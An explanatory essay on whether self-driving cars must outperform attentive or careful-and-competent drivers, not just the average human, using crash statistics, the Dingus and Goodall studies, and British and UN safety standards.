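# Whether self-driving cars must beat the best human drivers, not just impaired ones, to win public acceptance

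## The claim and the drivers it compares

A self-driving car has an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that does all the driving in at least some places and conditions without anyone having to supervise from the driver's seat. A robotaxi is a self-driving car that the public hails for single trips. The usual argument that these cars are safe is that they crash less often than human drivers on average. But that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so some critics conclude that the cars must outperform attentive drivers with good judgement before the public will accept them.

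In *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, Bonnefon considers a self-driving car that has nine crashes for every ten that average human drivers have over the same distance. Switching to it would make average and below-average drivers safer but put anyone who drives a lot better than average at greater risk. A driver who is always sober behind the wheel, never touches a phone there and slows down near schools may well be in the second group, but cannot easily find out. Most people go years between crashes, so a clean record is weak evidence of a low risk. Some of the crashes that careful drivers do have are also other people's fault, and no amount of care will prevent those.

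### Which human driver

The phrase "average human driver" refers to the crash rate of all human driving combined, including impaired and distracted driving. Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?*, from about the end of 2017, put the American figure at roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

An impaired driver is drunk, drugged or very tired. Distraction is a separate failing, since a sober, rested driver may still be texting. An attentive driver is sober, rested and watching the road. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, has based a liability rule on roughly this kind of driver. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), liability for a crash under this rule depends on whether an attentive and unimpaired "reasonable human driver" could have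 resolved the situation.

An attentive driver can still misjudge the road. A careful and competent driver is attentive but also anticipates danger and adjusts speed and position to it, and several laws use this driver as their standard. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024), a careful driver obeys traffic law, anticipates hazards and drives defensively, while a competent one has the skill, knowledge and judgement to control the vehicle and adapt to the road. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, warns that an overly cautious reference driver would make the car too conservative to be a useful way to get around.

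Finally, the best drivers are the people with the lowest long-run crash risk, a smaller group than attentive drivers. But the same person can be an attentive driver at noon and an impaired one at midnight, so "impaired drivers" and "attentive drivers" are better read as kinds of driving than as separate populations.

Whether a self-driving car counts as safer than a human depends on which drivers it is compared with, as some invented numbers show. Suppose human drivers overall have 100 crashes over a certain distance, and that over the same distance attentive drivers would have 70, careful and competent drivers 50 and the best drivers 30. A car that has 90 crashes is safer than the average human driver but more dangerous than an attentive one. A car that has 60 is safer than an attentive driver but more dangerous than a careful and competent one. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise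 either car as "safer than a human driver".

Companies have known for years that "human driver" is an ambiguous benchmark. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, acknowledged that nobody had yet produced a fully satisfactory set of metrics for "at least as safe as a human driver". It said it wanted a benchmark based on a "nominal safe driver" because human ability varies so widely. Cruise, a former rival, compared its first million driverless miles with 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. That was a sensible match for the work its cars did, but it does not represent private motorists well.

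### What "safer" measures

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. In the third quarter of 2026 Waymo reported 201 collisions over 33.3 million miles in California. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives this as 6.0 per million miles. Dividing by distance makes fleets of different sizes comparable, but it doesn't show whether the total number of crashes is growing. Bonnefon imagines human drivers who kill seven people over a billion miles and self-driving cars that kill five over the same distance. If everybody switches and then travels twice as far because the ride is pleasant, deaths rise from seven to ten a year even though each mile is safer.

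Severity is how much harm a crash does. California's regulator counts any contact, however minor, so a scraped bumper and a broken leg each add one to Waymo's total. Comparing Waymo's 6.0 contacts per million miles with human drivers' 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles would misleadingly make Waymo look hundreds of times worse. Crash rates should be compared at similar levels of severity, and Waymo's 2020 paper outlines separate comparisons for different levels.

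The crashes people care about most are the rarest. At the human average of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the miles Waymo drove in California in one quarter would produce about 0.4 deaths, so a quarter without any would prove very little. Nidhi Kalra, an information scientist at the research institute RAND, calculated with a colleague in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, perhaps billions, to demonstrate a lower death rate than the average driver's. Minor collisions provide evidence much sooner, but a car that has fewer of them may not also have fewer fatal crashes.

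Third-party risk is the danger a driver creates for people outside the vehicle. It can rise as the risk to passengers falls. In Bonnefon's example, a car that passes closer to a cyclist keeps its own occupants safer from traffic on the other side but puts the cyclist in more danger. One such pass hardly matters, but across tens of thousands of cars it means slightly fewer injured passengers and slightly more injured cyclists. Regulators have acted on effects this small. A British study in 1996 attributed two or three additional pedestrian deaths a year to bull bars, the metal guards on the front of some cars, and the European Union eventually banned them.

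The point applies even more strongly to robotaxis because they often drive with nobody inside. According to Hubbard, 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in that quarter had no rider aboard. On those miles, only people outside the car are in danger, and they get no trip in return.

The dealer's offer also affects the neighbours. If the careful driver accepts a car that is only slightly better than average, the people nearby may be in more danger than before, but if a habitual drunk driver accepts it, they are almost certainly in less. Safety specialists say automated driving has a positive risk balance when it causes less total harm than the human driving it replaces, so the balance depends on who was driving before.

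### Four versions of the claim

People who say that self-driving cars must be "better than good drivers" may mean any of the following, or may slide from one to another:

1. The car must beat the average human driver.
2. The car must beat attentive drivers.
3. The car must beat the best drivers, or the driver each person believes they are.
4. The car must avoid every crash that a careful person would have avoided.

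The weakest demand is that self-driving cars beat the average driver, and there is a serious humanitarian argument for it. Kalra's team at RAND modelled many possible futures in which the cars were released when they were 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average driver. Releasing them at 10 percent saved some 500,000 lives between 2020 and 2050 compared with waiting for much higher standards. Koopman replied that 10 percent was "cutting it pretty close" and suggested ten times safer than average, because the evidence that a car is safe is uncertain and a large margin protects the public if the estimate turns out wrong. That reason has nothing to do with drunk drivers in the baseline, so somebody could accept the average as the right comparison and still want the margin. The psychologist Azim Shariff warned in the same article that a low bar could mean more accidents at first and a public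 backlash. If he is right, the RAND figure depends on the public being patient enough to wait for the benefits.

Requiring self-driving cars to beat attentive drivers removes impaired and distracted driving from the baseline, so the cars get no credit for being unable to get drunk. A 2018 essay in Scientific American made an early form of this argument, granting that self-driving cars do not get tired or angry but denying that they could yet match an attentive human's skill and anticipation in ambiguous situations. The technology has improved considerably since then, but the comparison with attentive drivers remains relevant. The counterargument is that a car that replaces a drunk driver saves lives even if it is no safer than a sober one. I think each side is right about different people, because a sober buyer needs to know how the car compares with sober driving, while a pedestrian outside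 a bar at closing time is safer with any car that drives better than a drunk.

The demand that self-driving cars beat the best human drivers combines how often the safest drivers actually crash with how well people believe they drive. Most drivers rate themselves above average, so a car could outperform every driver on record and still fall short of how well people think they drive.

The demand that a self-driving car avoid every crash a careful person would have avoided is different because it concerns single events. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. First responders reported no injuries. Axios' *Robot vs. human* reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that in its computer modelling a "fully attentive human driver" would have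 hit the child at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so by those figures the human driver would have hit the child with more than five times the energy. Koopman replied that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand or taken another route, and would not have needed a panic stop.

Waymo and Koopman could both be correct, because Waymo was describing collision avoidance, which is braking or steering once an emergency has begun, while Koopman was describing conflict avoidance, which is driving so that the emergency does not arise. A car could fail Koopman's test in a particular situation however low its crash rate. Even if it crashed a tenth as often as the best drivers, some of its crashes might be ones that humans would have avoided.

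### What acceptance means

*Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says poor benchmarks of human driving hinder the "social acceptance" of automated vehicles. The phrase covers at least four attitudes: willingness to ride in a robotaxi, willingness to buy a self-driving car, tolerance of such cars on local streets, and support for a law against human driving. A person can hold any one of these without the others. Science News reported a survey in which 85 percent of American baby boomers and 73 percent of millennials were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, but that finding doesn't show whether the same people objected to the cars driving on their streets.

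Each attitude also involves comparing the self-driving car with a different alternative, and so with a different human driver. A robotaxi passenger is often choosing between the robotaxi and a professional driver they don't know. The passenger's own driving skill may not affect that choice, and after a bad ride they don't have to take another.

Buying a self-driving car is a larger commitment than riding in one. Klender (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* that Tesla began selling the Cybercab to private customers in November 2026 for $29,990 plus a $299 monthly subscription. The two-seater has no steering wheel or pedals, so an owner who loses confidence in the software during a trip cannot take over. Buyers are therefore likely to compare the software with their own driving.

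People who live near self-driving cars but don't ride in them bear a third-party risk they didn't choose. The human traffic around them already includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the average human driver is a more natural comparison for them than for someone buying a car. A law against human driving would force even careful drivers to switch, so it needs a stronger justification than an offer they can refuse.

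Riding is the form of acceptance with the most behaviour to study, because robotaxis now carry many passengers. The market research firm Berg Insight put the world fleet at 6,500 vehicles at the end of 2025. Services are concentrated in the United States, China and the Middle East, with recent launches in Europe, South Korea and Singapore (Malinga, 2026, *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn*). Waymo operates in 15 American cities and lists 15 more as next (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, and by September about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to Hubbard. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, estimates Waymo's fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles. Tesla runs robotaxis in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, but its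 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have human supervisors (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). In China the largest technology companies compete in the same business. Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities worldwide by October, including those where it only tests. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports that it drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter, less than Waymo drove in California.

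## How impaired and distracted driving raises the human average

The gap between the average human driver and an attentive one depends on how much impaired or distracted driving there is and how dangerous it is. Let *p* be the share of all miles that people drive while impaired or distracted, and let *k* be the crash risk on those miles as a multiple of an attentive driver's. If an attentive driver's risk counts as 1, the attentive miles contribute 1 − *p* to the average and the other miles contribute *pk*. Adding the two gives:

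average = (1 − *p*) + *pk* = 1 + *p*(*k* − 1)

To match attentive drivers, a self-driving car must therefore crash less often than the average human driver by this proportion:

required cut = 1 − 1 / (1 + *p*(*k* − 1))

Suppose, hypothetically, that attentive driving covers 90% of miles at 1 crash per million miles, and impaired driving covers the other 10% at 11. In ten million miles there would be 9 attentive crashes and 11 impaired ones, for an average of 2 per million. A self-driving car with 1.5 crashes per million miles would be 25% safer than average and much safer than an impaired driver, but an attentive driver who switched to it would have 50% more crashes than before. The car would have to be 50% safer than average to match attentive driving.

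Impaired drivers have 55% of the crashes in this example, but the required cut is only 50% because sober drivers would also crash occasionally on the miles that impaired drivers now drive. If *s* is the share of crashes that happen during impaired or distracted driving, the required cut also equals (*s* − *p*) / (1 − *p*). This version is useful because official statistics usually report something close to *s*. The cut is almost as large as *s* when the bad driving is rare, but can be much smaller when such driving is common.

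### What the death statistics show

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency, counted 39,254 traffic deaths in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million miles. The total has fallen since. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths for 2025, a rate of 1.10, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a further 2.5% drop in the first half of 2026. The latest full breakdown by behaviour, in NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), is for 2024:

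| Deaths in crashes involving | Number | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A driver over the alcohol limit of 0.08 | 11,904 | 30% |
| A speeding driver | 11,288 | 29% |
| A distracted driver | 3,208 | 8.2% |
| A drowsy driver | 644 | 1.6% |

Adding the shares would count many deaths twice, because the same drivers often drink and speed. According to NHTSA's *Speeding* (2026), 37% of speeding drivers in fatal crashes were over the alcohol limit, compared with 17% of the others. Of the 41,912 drivers of cars and light trucks in fatal crashes, 13,509 (32%) were drunk, speeding or both, so about two-thirds were neither.

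NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) counts every death in a crash involving a drunk driver, whether or not alcohol caused the crash. These crashes accounted for 30% of traffic deaths, but drunk drivers made up only 20% of the drivers in fatal crashes, because many of the crashes also involved a sober driver. The 20% figure is better for comparing a self-driving car with a sober driver, since both share the road with drunk drivers. If people drive only a small share of miles drunk, a self-driving car needs to be in about a fifth fewer fatal crashes per mile than the average driver to match a sober one.

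Most people killed in drunk-driving crashes are in the drunk driver's own vehicle. In 2024, 8,730 of the 11,904 people killed were impaired drivers or their passengers, and the other 3,174 were in other vehicles, on foot or on bicycles. Someone who never drives drunk or rides with a drunk driver is at risk only of being in the second group.

The share of drivers who are drunk also varies by time of day and day of the week. Drunk drivers made up 35% of drivers in fatal crashes on weekend nights but 8% during the day on weekdays. A self-driving car that operates mainly on Saturday nights therefore has an easier human average to beat than one that takes people to work, but it must beat that average by more to match sober drivers.

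The figures for distraction and drowsiness are probably far too low, because no breath test can detect either. NHTSA cites an estimate from in-car recordings that distraction played a part in 29% of all crashes and 10,546 deaths in 2019, more than three times the number of deaths in the table. Estimates for drowsiness vary even more widely. NHTSA gives a range of 2% to 20% of deaths and cites an earlier study that found drowsiness may have contributed to 21% of fatal crashes.

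The mixture formula offers a rough check on the drowsiness figures. GHSA's *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* (2026), from the association of state highway safety offices, estimates that people are drowsy during 1.57% of ordinary driving. If drowsy drivers accounted for only 1.6% of deaths, drowsy driving would be 1.02 times as deadly as alert driving, which is hard to believe. If they accounted for 21%, it would be about 17 times as deadly. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes, United States, 2017–2021* (2024) tried to get around the limits of police reports by building a model from crashes that investigators had studied in depth, with interviews and medical records. It used the model to estimate drowsiness among 208,727 drivers in fatal crashes.

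### What cameras inside cars recorded

Crash records alone cannot show how dangerous a behaviour is, because they leave out the trips on which people did the same thing and arrived safely. Naturalistic driving studies include those trips because they record volunteers' everyday driving. The largest, which finished collecting data in 2015, followed more than 3,500 American drivers over three years and 30 million miles. In 2016 Thomas Dingus and colleagues at Virginia Tech used its data to compare 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage with 19,732 short samples of driving in which nothing went wrong.

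Their baseline was "model driving", in which the driver was sober, rested, attentive and cautious. For each risky behaviour they calculated an odds ratio, which for events as rare as crashes is close to *k* in the mixture formula. NHTSA lists their results for distractions. Multiplying each behaviour's share of driving by its extra risk gives *p*(*k* − 1), the amount it adds to the average:

| Distraction | Risk compared with model driving | Share of driving | Added to the average, as a share of model-driving risk |
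|---|---|---|---|
| Texting on a handheld phone | 6.1 | 1.9% | 9.7% |
| Reaching for an object other than a phone | 9.1 | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| Looking at something outside | 7.1 | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| Talking on a handheld phone | 2.2 | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Adjusting the radio | 1.9 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Eating | 1.8 | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Dialling a handheld phone | 12.2 | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Dialling is twice as dangerous as texting but adds about a ninth as much to the average, because drivers spend so little time on it. The estimate of dialling's risk is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.6 to 26.4.

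Estimates of a distraction's risk depend on what researchers compare it with. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety used the same recordings to compare phone use just before crashes with phone use in ordinary driving. It found that tasks requiring drivers to look at and handle a phone nearly doubled the odds of a crash, whereas Dingus and colleagues put handheld phone use at 3.6 times the risk. The two categories are not identical, but part of the gap may also be because ordinary driving already includes many other distractions.

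Taken together, distractions were present in 52% of the ordinary driving and 68% of the crashes, and roughly doubled the crash risk. Distracted driving is very common and moderately dangerous, whereas in the invented example a small minority drove terribly.

### How much safer model driving is

In *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, Noah Goodall (2021), a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, turned these results into a target for self-driving cars. Model driving accounted for only 12.3% of the crashes in the Dingus study, but Goodall calculated from the distraction figures that it made up 18.7% of ordinary driving. The average driver's risk is therefore about 1.5 times that of model driving (18.7 divided by 12.3). The average crash rate, weighted to match the ages of American drivers, was 20.2 per million miles, so the rate for model driving is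 about 13.5, which is 33% lower.

Goodall also estimated the rate for driving that is free of one kind of failing but may include any of the others:

| Kind of driving | Crashes per million miles | Below the average by |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 20.2 | – |
| Sober | 20.1 | 0.5% |
| Rested | 20.1 | 0.6% |
| Free of impairment | 19.5 | 3% |
| Cautious | 14.8 | 27% |
| Attentive | 13.5 | 33% |
| Model driving | 13.5 | 33% |

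Someone who never drinks before driving but is otherwise as distracted and hasty as everybody else crashes almost exactly as often as the average driver. Nearly all the reduction in crashes comes from paying attention, and more than four-fifths of the driving in the study fell short of the model standard. People who think they are better than average because they don't drive drunk differ from only a small part of the driving that makes up that average.

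This is consistent with alcohol's prominence in the death statistics because the two sources count different crashes. Goodall's rate of 20.2 includes bumps that cause no damage and is almost ten times the rate of police-reported crashes. Distraction causes many of these minor collisions, while alcohol and speed feature more in the deadly ones. NHTSA found speeding in 8% of crashes that only damaged property, 13% of those that injured somebody and 28% of those that killed somebody.

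For this reason, Goodall's 33% should not be applied to deaths without further evidence. Goodall does apply it, lowering the benchmark for deaths inside passenger cars from 0.28 to 0.19 per 100 million person-miles. That assumes bad driving raises minor and fatal crashes by the same proportion, which the speeding figures contradict. A margin of about a third is well supported for crashes of all kinds. For deaths, alcohol alone justifies a margin of about a fifth, and nobody can say from police records how much speeding, tiredness and phones should add.

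Testing against the all-crash benchmark is much quicker than testing against one for deaths, which takes hundreds of millions of miles. Goodall calculates that 222,400 miles without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, that a car does at least as well as model driving.

### Age and experience

The share of drivers in fatal crashes who were speeding or drunk varies with age. In 2024, 39% of male drivers aged 15 to 20 in fatal crashes were speeding, compared with 8% of men aged 75 or over. For women in the same age groups, the figures were 20% and 5%. Drunk driving peaked among drivers aged 21 to 24, with 28% of those in fatal crashes over the alcohol limit, compared with 7% of those aged 75 or over. These percentages cover only drivers in fatal crashes, so they do not show which age group crashes most often per mile. They do suggest that alcohol and speeding raise the crash rate of young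 men much more than that of older women.

Age can also change how dangerous a distraction is. *Distracted driving*, a research review by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports a significant rise in crash risk for drivers under 30 and over 64, so the same distraction may have a higher *k* for a teenager or a pensioner than for a 45-year-old.

Inexperience is harder to isolate, since most new drivers are also young. A sober, attentive 17-year-old may still not recognise when a car is about to pull out. The average rate of 13.5 for attentive driving includes both beginners and experienced drivers, so a self-driving car that matches it may still be more dangerous than an experienced, attentive driver.

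In Goodall's figures, drivers with a child in the rear seat had 6.7 crashes per million miles, half the rate of model driving and a third of the overall average. The child may make people drive more gently, or parents may take their children on safer roads at safer times. Either way, a car only slightly safer than attentive drivers would still crash more often than cars did on these trips.

Among drivers in fatal crashes, 20% of those who were speeding had another crash on record from the previous five years, only slightly more than the 16% of those who were not speeding. The difference in licensing was larger, with 27% of the speeding drivers lacking a valid licence, compared with 14% of the others.

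### Why "94% human error" does not mean 94% preventable

People often argue that human error causes 94% of crashes, so self-driving cars could prevent nearly all of them. If that were right, the choice of human benchmark would hardly matter, because self-driving cars would easily beat every driver.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2013) traced claims that human error causes "over 90%" of crashes to several studies and identified a 2008 NHTSA survey of crash causes as the probable main source. Investigators for that survey chose a "critical reason" for each crash, meaning the last failure in the chain of events before it. A 2015 NHTSA summary attributed this last failure to the driver in 94% of crashes. The other studies used different definitions. A British study from 1980, for example, reached 95% by including pedestrians' errors.

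The last failure before a crash is seldom the only one. In *The Deadly Myth That Human Error Causes Most Car Crashes*, Zipper (2021) describes a crash that police would almost certainly blame on the driver, although fog hid the view, the road design did nothing to slow traffic before an intersection, and the SUV's weight made the impact worse. NHTSA's 2015 summary stated that the critical reason for a crash was not the same as its cause. But Zipper points out that a page on the agency's website omitted this distinction and attributed 94% of serious crashes to human error.

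A more basic problem with the 94% figure is that the survey did not measure how often drivers make mistakes without crashing. The Dingus study does allow that comparison. Some failing by the driver was present in 87.7% of its crashes but also, by Goodall's calculation, in 81.3% of ordinary driving. Putting both figures into the formula gives (0.877 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 34%, so about a third of crashes would disappear if everyone drove to the model standard. The two studies define failings differently, so 34% is not a corrected version of 94%. But the comparison shows that a high share of crashes proves little when the same behaviour is almost as common in uneventful driving.

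The share of crashes caused by human error also differs from the share automation could prevent, because a faultless self-driving car can still be hit by a human driver. Goodall notes that a 94% reduction in crashes would require eliminating all human driving.

In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020), Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined more than 5,000 crashes from the NHTSA survey, all serious enough for an ambulance to be called and at least one vehicle to be towed. They sorted the drivers' failings into five kinds: perceiving hazards, predicting what others would do, planning (which includes the choice of speed), controlling the vehicle, and incapacitation by alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep. They then asked which crashes would remain if every vehicle were self-driving and its only advantages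 over people were better perception and immunity to incapacitation.

These advantages would prevent 33% of the crashes: the 23% that involved only perception failings and the 10% that involved incapacitation. The other 67% could still happen. Poor planning contributed to 41% of all crashes in the sample, poor vehicle control to 23% and poor prediction to 17%, and some crashes fell into more than one group. A few crashes, such as those that followed a tyre blowout, were unavoidable.

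Self-driving cars don't have to be designed to speed. Mueller and colleagues' 33% is an estimate of the share of crashes the cars would avoid if designers copied human choices. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains that the remaining two-thirds might be avoided if companies program the cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience, for example by driving more slowly than people do where there are many pedestrians. Passengers in a hurry may dislike the slower driving.

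Transport Topics' *Study* quotes Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, who said even the estimate of a third gave the technology too much credit. The institute acknowledged that it had assumed perfect sensors and systems that never malfunctioned. As an example of what can go wrong, it cited the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The automated driving system struggled to identify Herzberg at the side of the road, then failed to predict that she would cross or take the right evasive action.

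Six years later, there is much better evidence about what the cars can do. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Cummings's doubts about 33% now look mistaken, at least for Waymo, but a 68% reduction is still far below 94%.

The institute's estimate and Goodall's are both 33% by coincidence. Goodall's is the gap between average and model driving, so it includes the benefit of driving cautiously. The institute's is the share of crashes that better perception and constant sobriety would prevent without any change in how cautiously vehicles drive.

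### Why attentive driving is hard to isolate

The formula removes bad driving from the average as if only attentive driving would remain, but drivers may replace one distraction with another. Somebody who puts down a phone may start adjusting the dashboard touchscreen, which Dingus and colleagues found carried 4.6 times the risk of model driving. If everybody who texts did this instead, the relative risk on those miles would fall from 6.1 to 4.6 rather than to 1, and the reduction would be less than a third of what the formula predicts.

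Self-driving cars don't get distracted by phones, so this objection doesn't affect how hard the 13.5 benchmark is for them to reach. It does affect how to interpret the benchmark, which comes from moments when people happened to be driving well. Those moments made up less than a fifth of the driving in the study. Most drivers who consider themselves attentive probably have a real crash rate between 13.5 and 20.2, and a car in that range could be safer than they are on average but worse than they are at their best.

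Attentive moments are not a random sample of driving. If people save their texting for empty roads and watch carefully in heavy traffic, attentive driving includes more of the difficult miles, and comparing it with distracted driving understates how much attention helps. If the most attentive drivers are also the most experienced, some of the apparent benefit of attention is due to skill. Comparing the same driver's attentive and distracted driving on the same road would help with both problems, but crashes are too rare for many such comparisons.

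Engineers can define an attentive driver in a model instead of searching for a real one. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used reconstructions of real fatal crashes to test both Waymo's system and a reference model, which is a computer model of how a defined human driver would respond. The modeled driver never picks up a phone, but someone has to decide how quickly that driver reacts and how much danger the driver should have anticipated.

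## How law and engineering define a careful, attentive driver

British courts were judging motorists against a hypothetical competent and careful driver long before engineers needed such a standard. Driving below that standard is careless driving, and driving far below it can be dangerous driving. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* calls "careful and competent" the legal benchmark for human drivers. British law has also applied this benchmark to self-driving software since 2024.

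### The British standard

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles with two aims: self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with the cars than without them. The second aim is a positive risk balance, which even a car that drives worse than a sober person could achieve if it mostly replaced drunk drivers. By including both aims, Parliament declined to accept the average human driver as a sufficient benchmark.

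Under the Act, a car passes the "self-driving test" if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The transport secretary must have particular regard to the statement when deciding whether a car passes. Each year the secretary must also assess how far the whole fleet's performance is consistent with the statement.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on legal reform, had spent four years reviewing the subject. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists the three standards on which they consulted:

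- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer overall than the average human driver

Requiring a car never to be at fault in a crash is a strict standard, because even careful drivers occasionally are. But it doesn't cover crashes that someone else starts and a better driver would have avoided.

All respondents agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. In January 2022 the commissions recommended that ministers choose the standard. The government then proposed "competent and careful", which 56% of respondents to its own consultation supported and 39% opposed. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet the proposed one or that it would reduce collisions.

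The argument resumed in 2025, when the government asked for evidence on what the statement should contain. Some respondents thought careful and competent driving was too low a standard for machines with such capabilities, and warned that it might reduce public acceptance. They have some support from a survey report by DG Cities, a British consultancy, which found that making the cars safer than the standard requires could significantly increase public backing. But participants in six workshops that the department commissioned gave the standard moderate support, and were more accepting of it once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. Many also found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous, so some of the resistance may be to the wording.

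The department set the minimum standard as "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. It argued that nobody had offered a measurable definition of a higher standard, and that respondents who tried to define one mostly described behaviour they also expected of careful and competent drivers. A stricter British rule would also go beyond the planned international one and probably delay self-driving cars.

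The draft statement of June 2026 has ten principles. Some are obvious, such as obeying traffic law and keeping control of the vehicle, but others affect the choice of human benchmark more directly. Cars should predict hazards as well as respond to them, so the standard covers conflict avoidance. They should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, so a company could not justify injuring more cyclists by injuring fewer passengers. Any human data a company uses for comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This excludes drunk, distracted and speeding drivers from the baseline, much as Goodall did with American data.

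The department will look for careful and competent behaviour rather than set a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Britain has no large fleets of self-driving cars to supply the data for such a target, and crash statistics would arrive only after a car was on the road. Officials reason that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as one. But good behaviour on a test is weaker evidence of a low crash rate for software than for people. Somebody who anticipates hazards well on a driving test can usually do so the next day, while software may handle a hundred junctions smoothly and then fail to recognise an unusual object. The annual review of the fleet would have to catch such failures.

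Regulators who test behaviour also differ over which human driver to use as the standard. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted driving examiners' framework and will apply it first to commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. The authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone proficient enough to start training as a driving examiner. Few motorists would qualify, so the Dutch standard is closer to the best drivers than to attentive ones.

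The British consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The transport technology association ITS UK backed the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The principles were still a draft that month, and Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027.

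### The driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157, a United Nations rule from 2021, covers systems that drive on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a study from the European Commission's research service, explains that the regulation uses two driver models to decide which crashes a system has to avoid. The system must prevent any crash that the modelled driver could have prevented, and the regulation treats all other crashes as unpreventable.

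The models cover three events: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes hard. The regulation's "competent and careful" model is an attentive driver with fixed reactions. For a car cutting in, it uses these values:

| Stage of the response | Value |
|---|---|
| The driver notices the other car once it drifts this far from the centre of its lane | 0.375 m |
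| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 s |
| Time to build up to full braking | 0.6 s |
| Full braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) |

Suppose a car cuts in while travelling 10 metres per second (22 mph) slower than the automated car. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres in the 1.15 seconds before the modelled driver starts braking, and by another 9.5 metres before the two speeds match, so the modelled driver needs about 21 metres to avoid a collision. The automated system must avoid a collision if the gap was 25 metres when the other car's drift became noticeable, but it is not required to if the gap was 15 metres.

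This driver is never distracted but does not think ahead. An experienced motorist who sees a car in the next lane closing fast on a slow lorry might ease off, because the car is likely to pull out, but the modelled driver waits until it starts to drift across. The driver in the regulation's other model, the fuzzy safety model, anticipates a little more, braking gently when a gap becomes uncomfortable and hard only if the danger grows.

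### Newer rules

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, not only on motorways. UN News (2026) reports that the cars must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test methods are credible, fit a data recorder and keep monitoring the cars after they go on sale. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Bennett Jones, identifies two legal instruments, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, and adds that a system may not modify itself by learning in real time.

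Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to do so.

Unlike Regulation 157, the new regulation describes the competent and careful driver only as a "general concept". Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they determined and applied the standard. They could use a reference model, a list of behaviours or both, and regulators would not presume any approach was better. This flexibility is sensible because no model with fixed reactions could cover every city street, but it also lets a company propose the standard of human driving that regulators will use to judge its cars.

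The European Commission set EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) and amended them in March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the main change was to remove limits on the number of vehicles that authorities can approve for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. This change affects car park operators more than robotaxi passengers.

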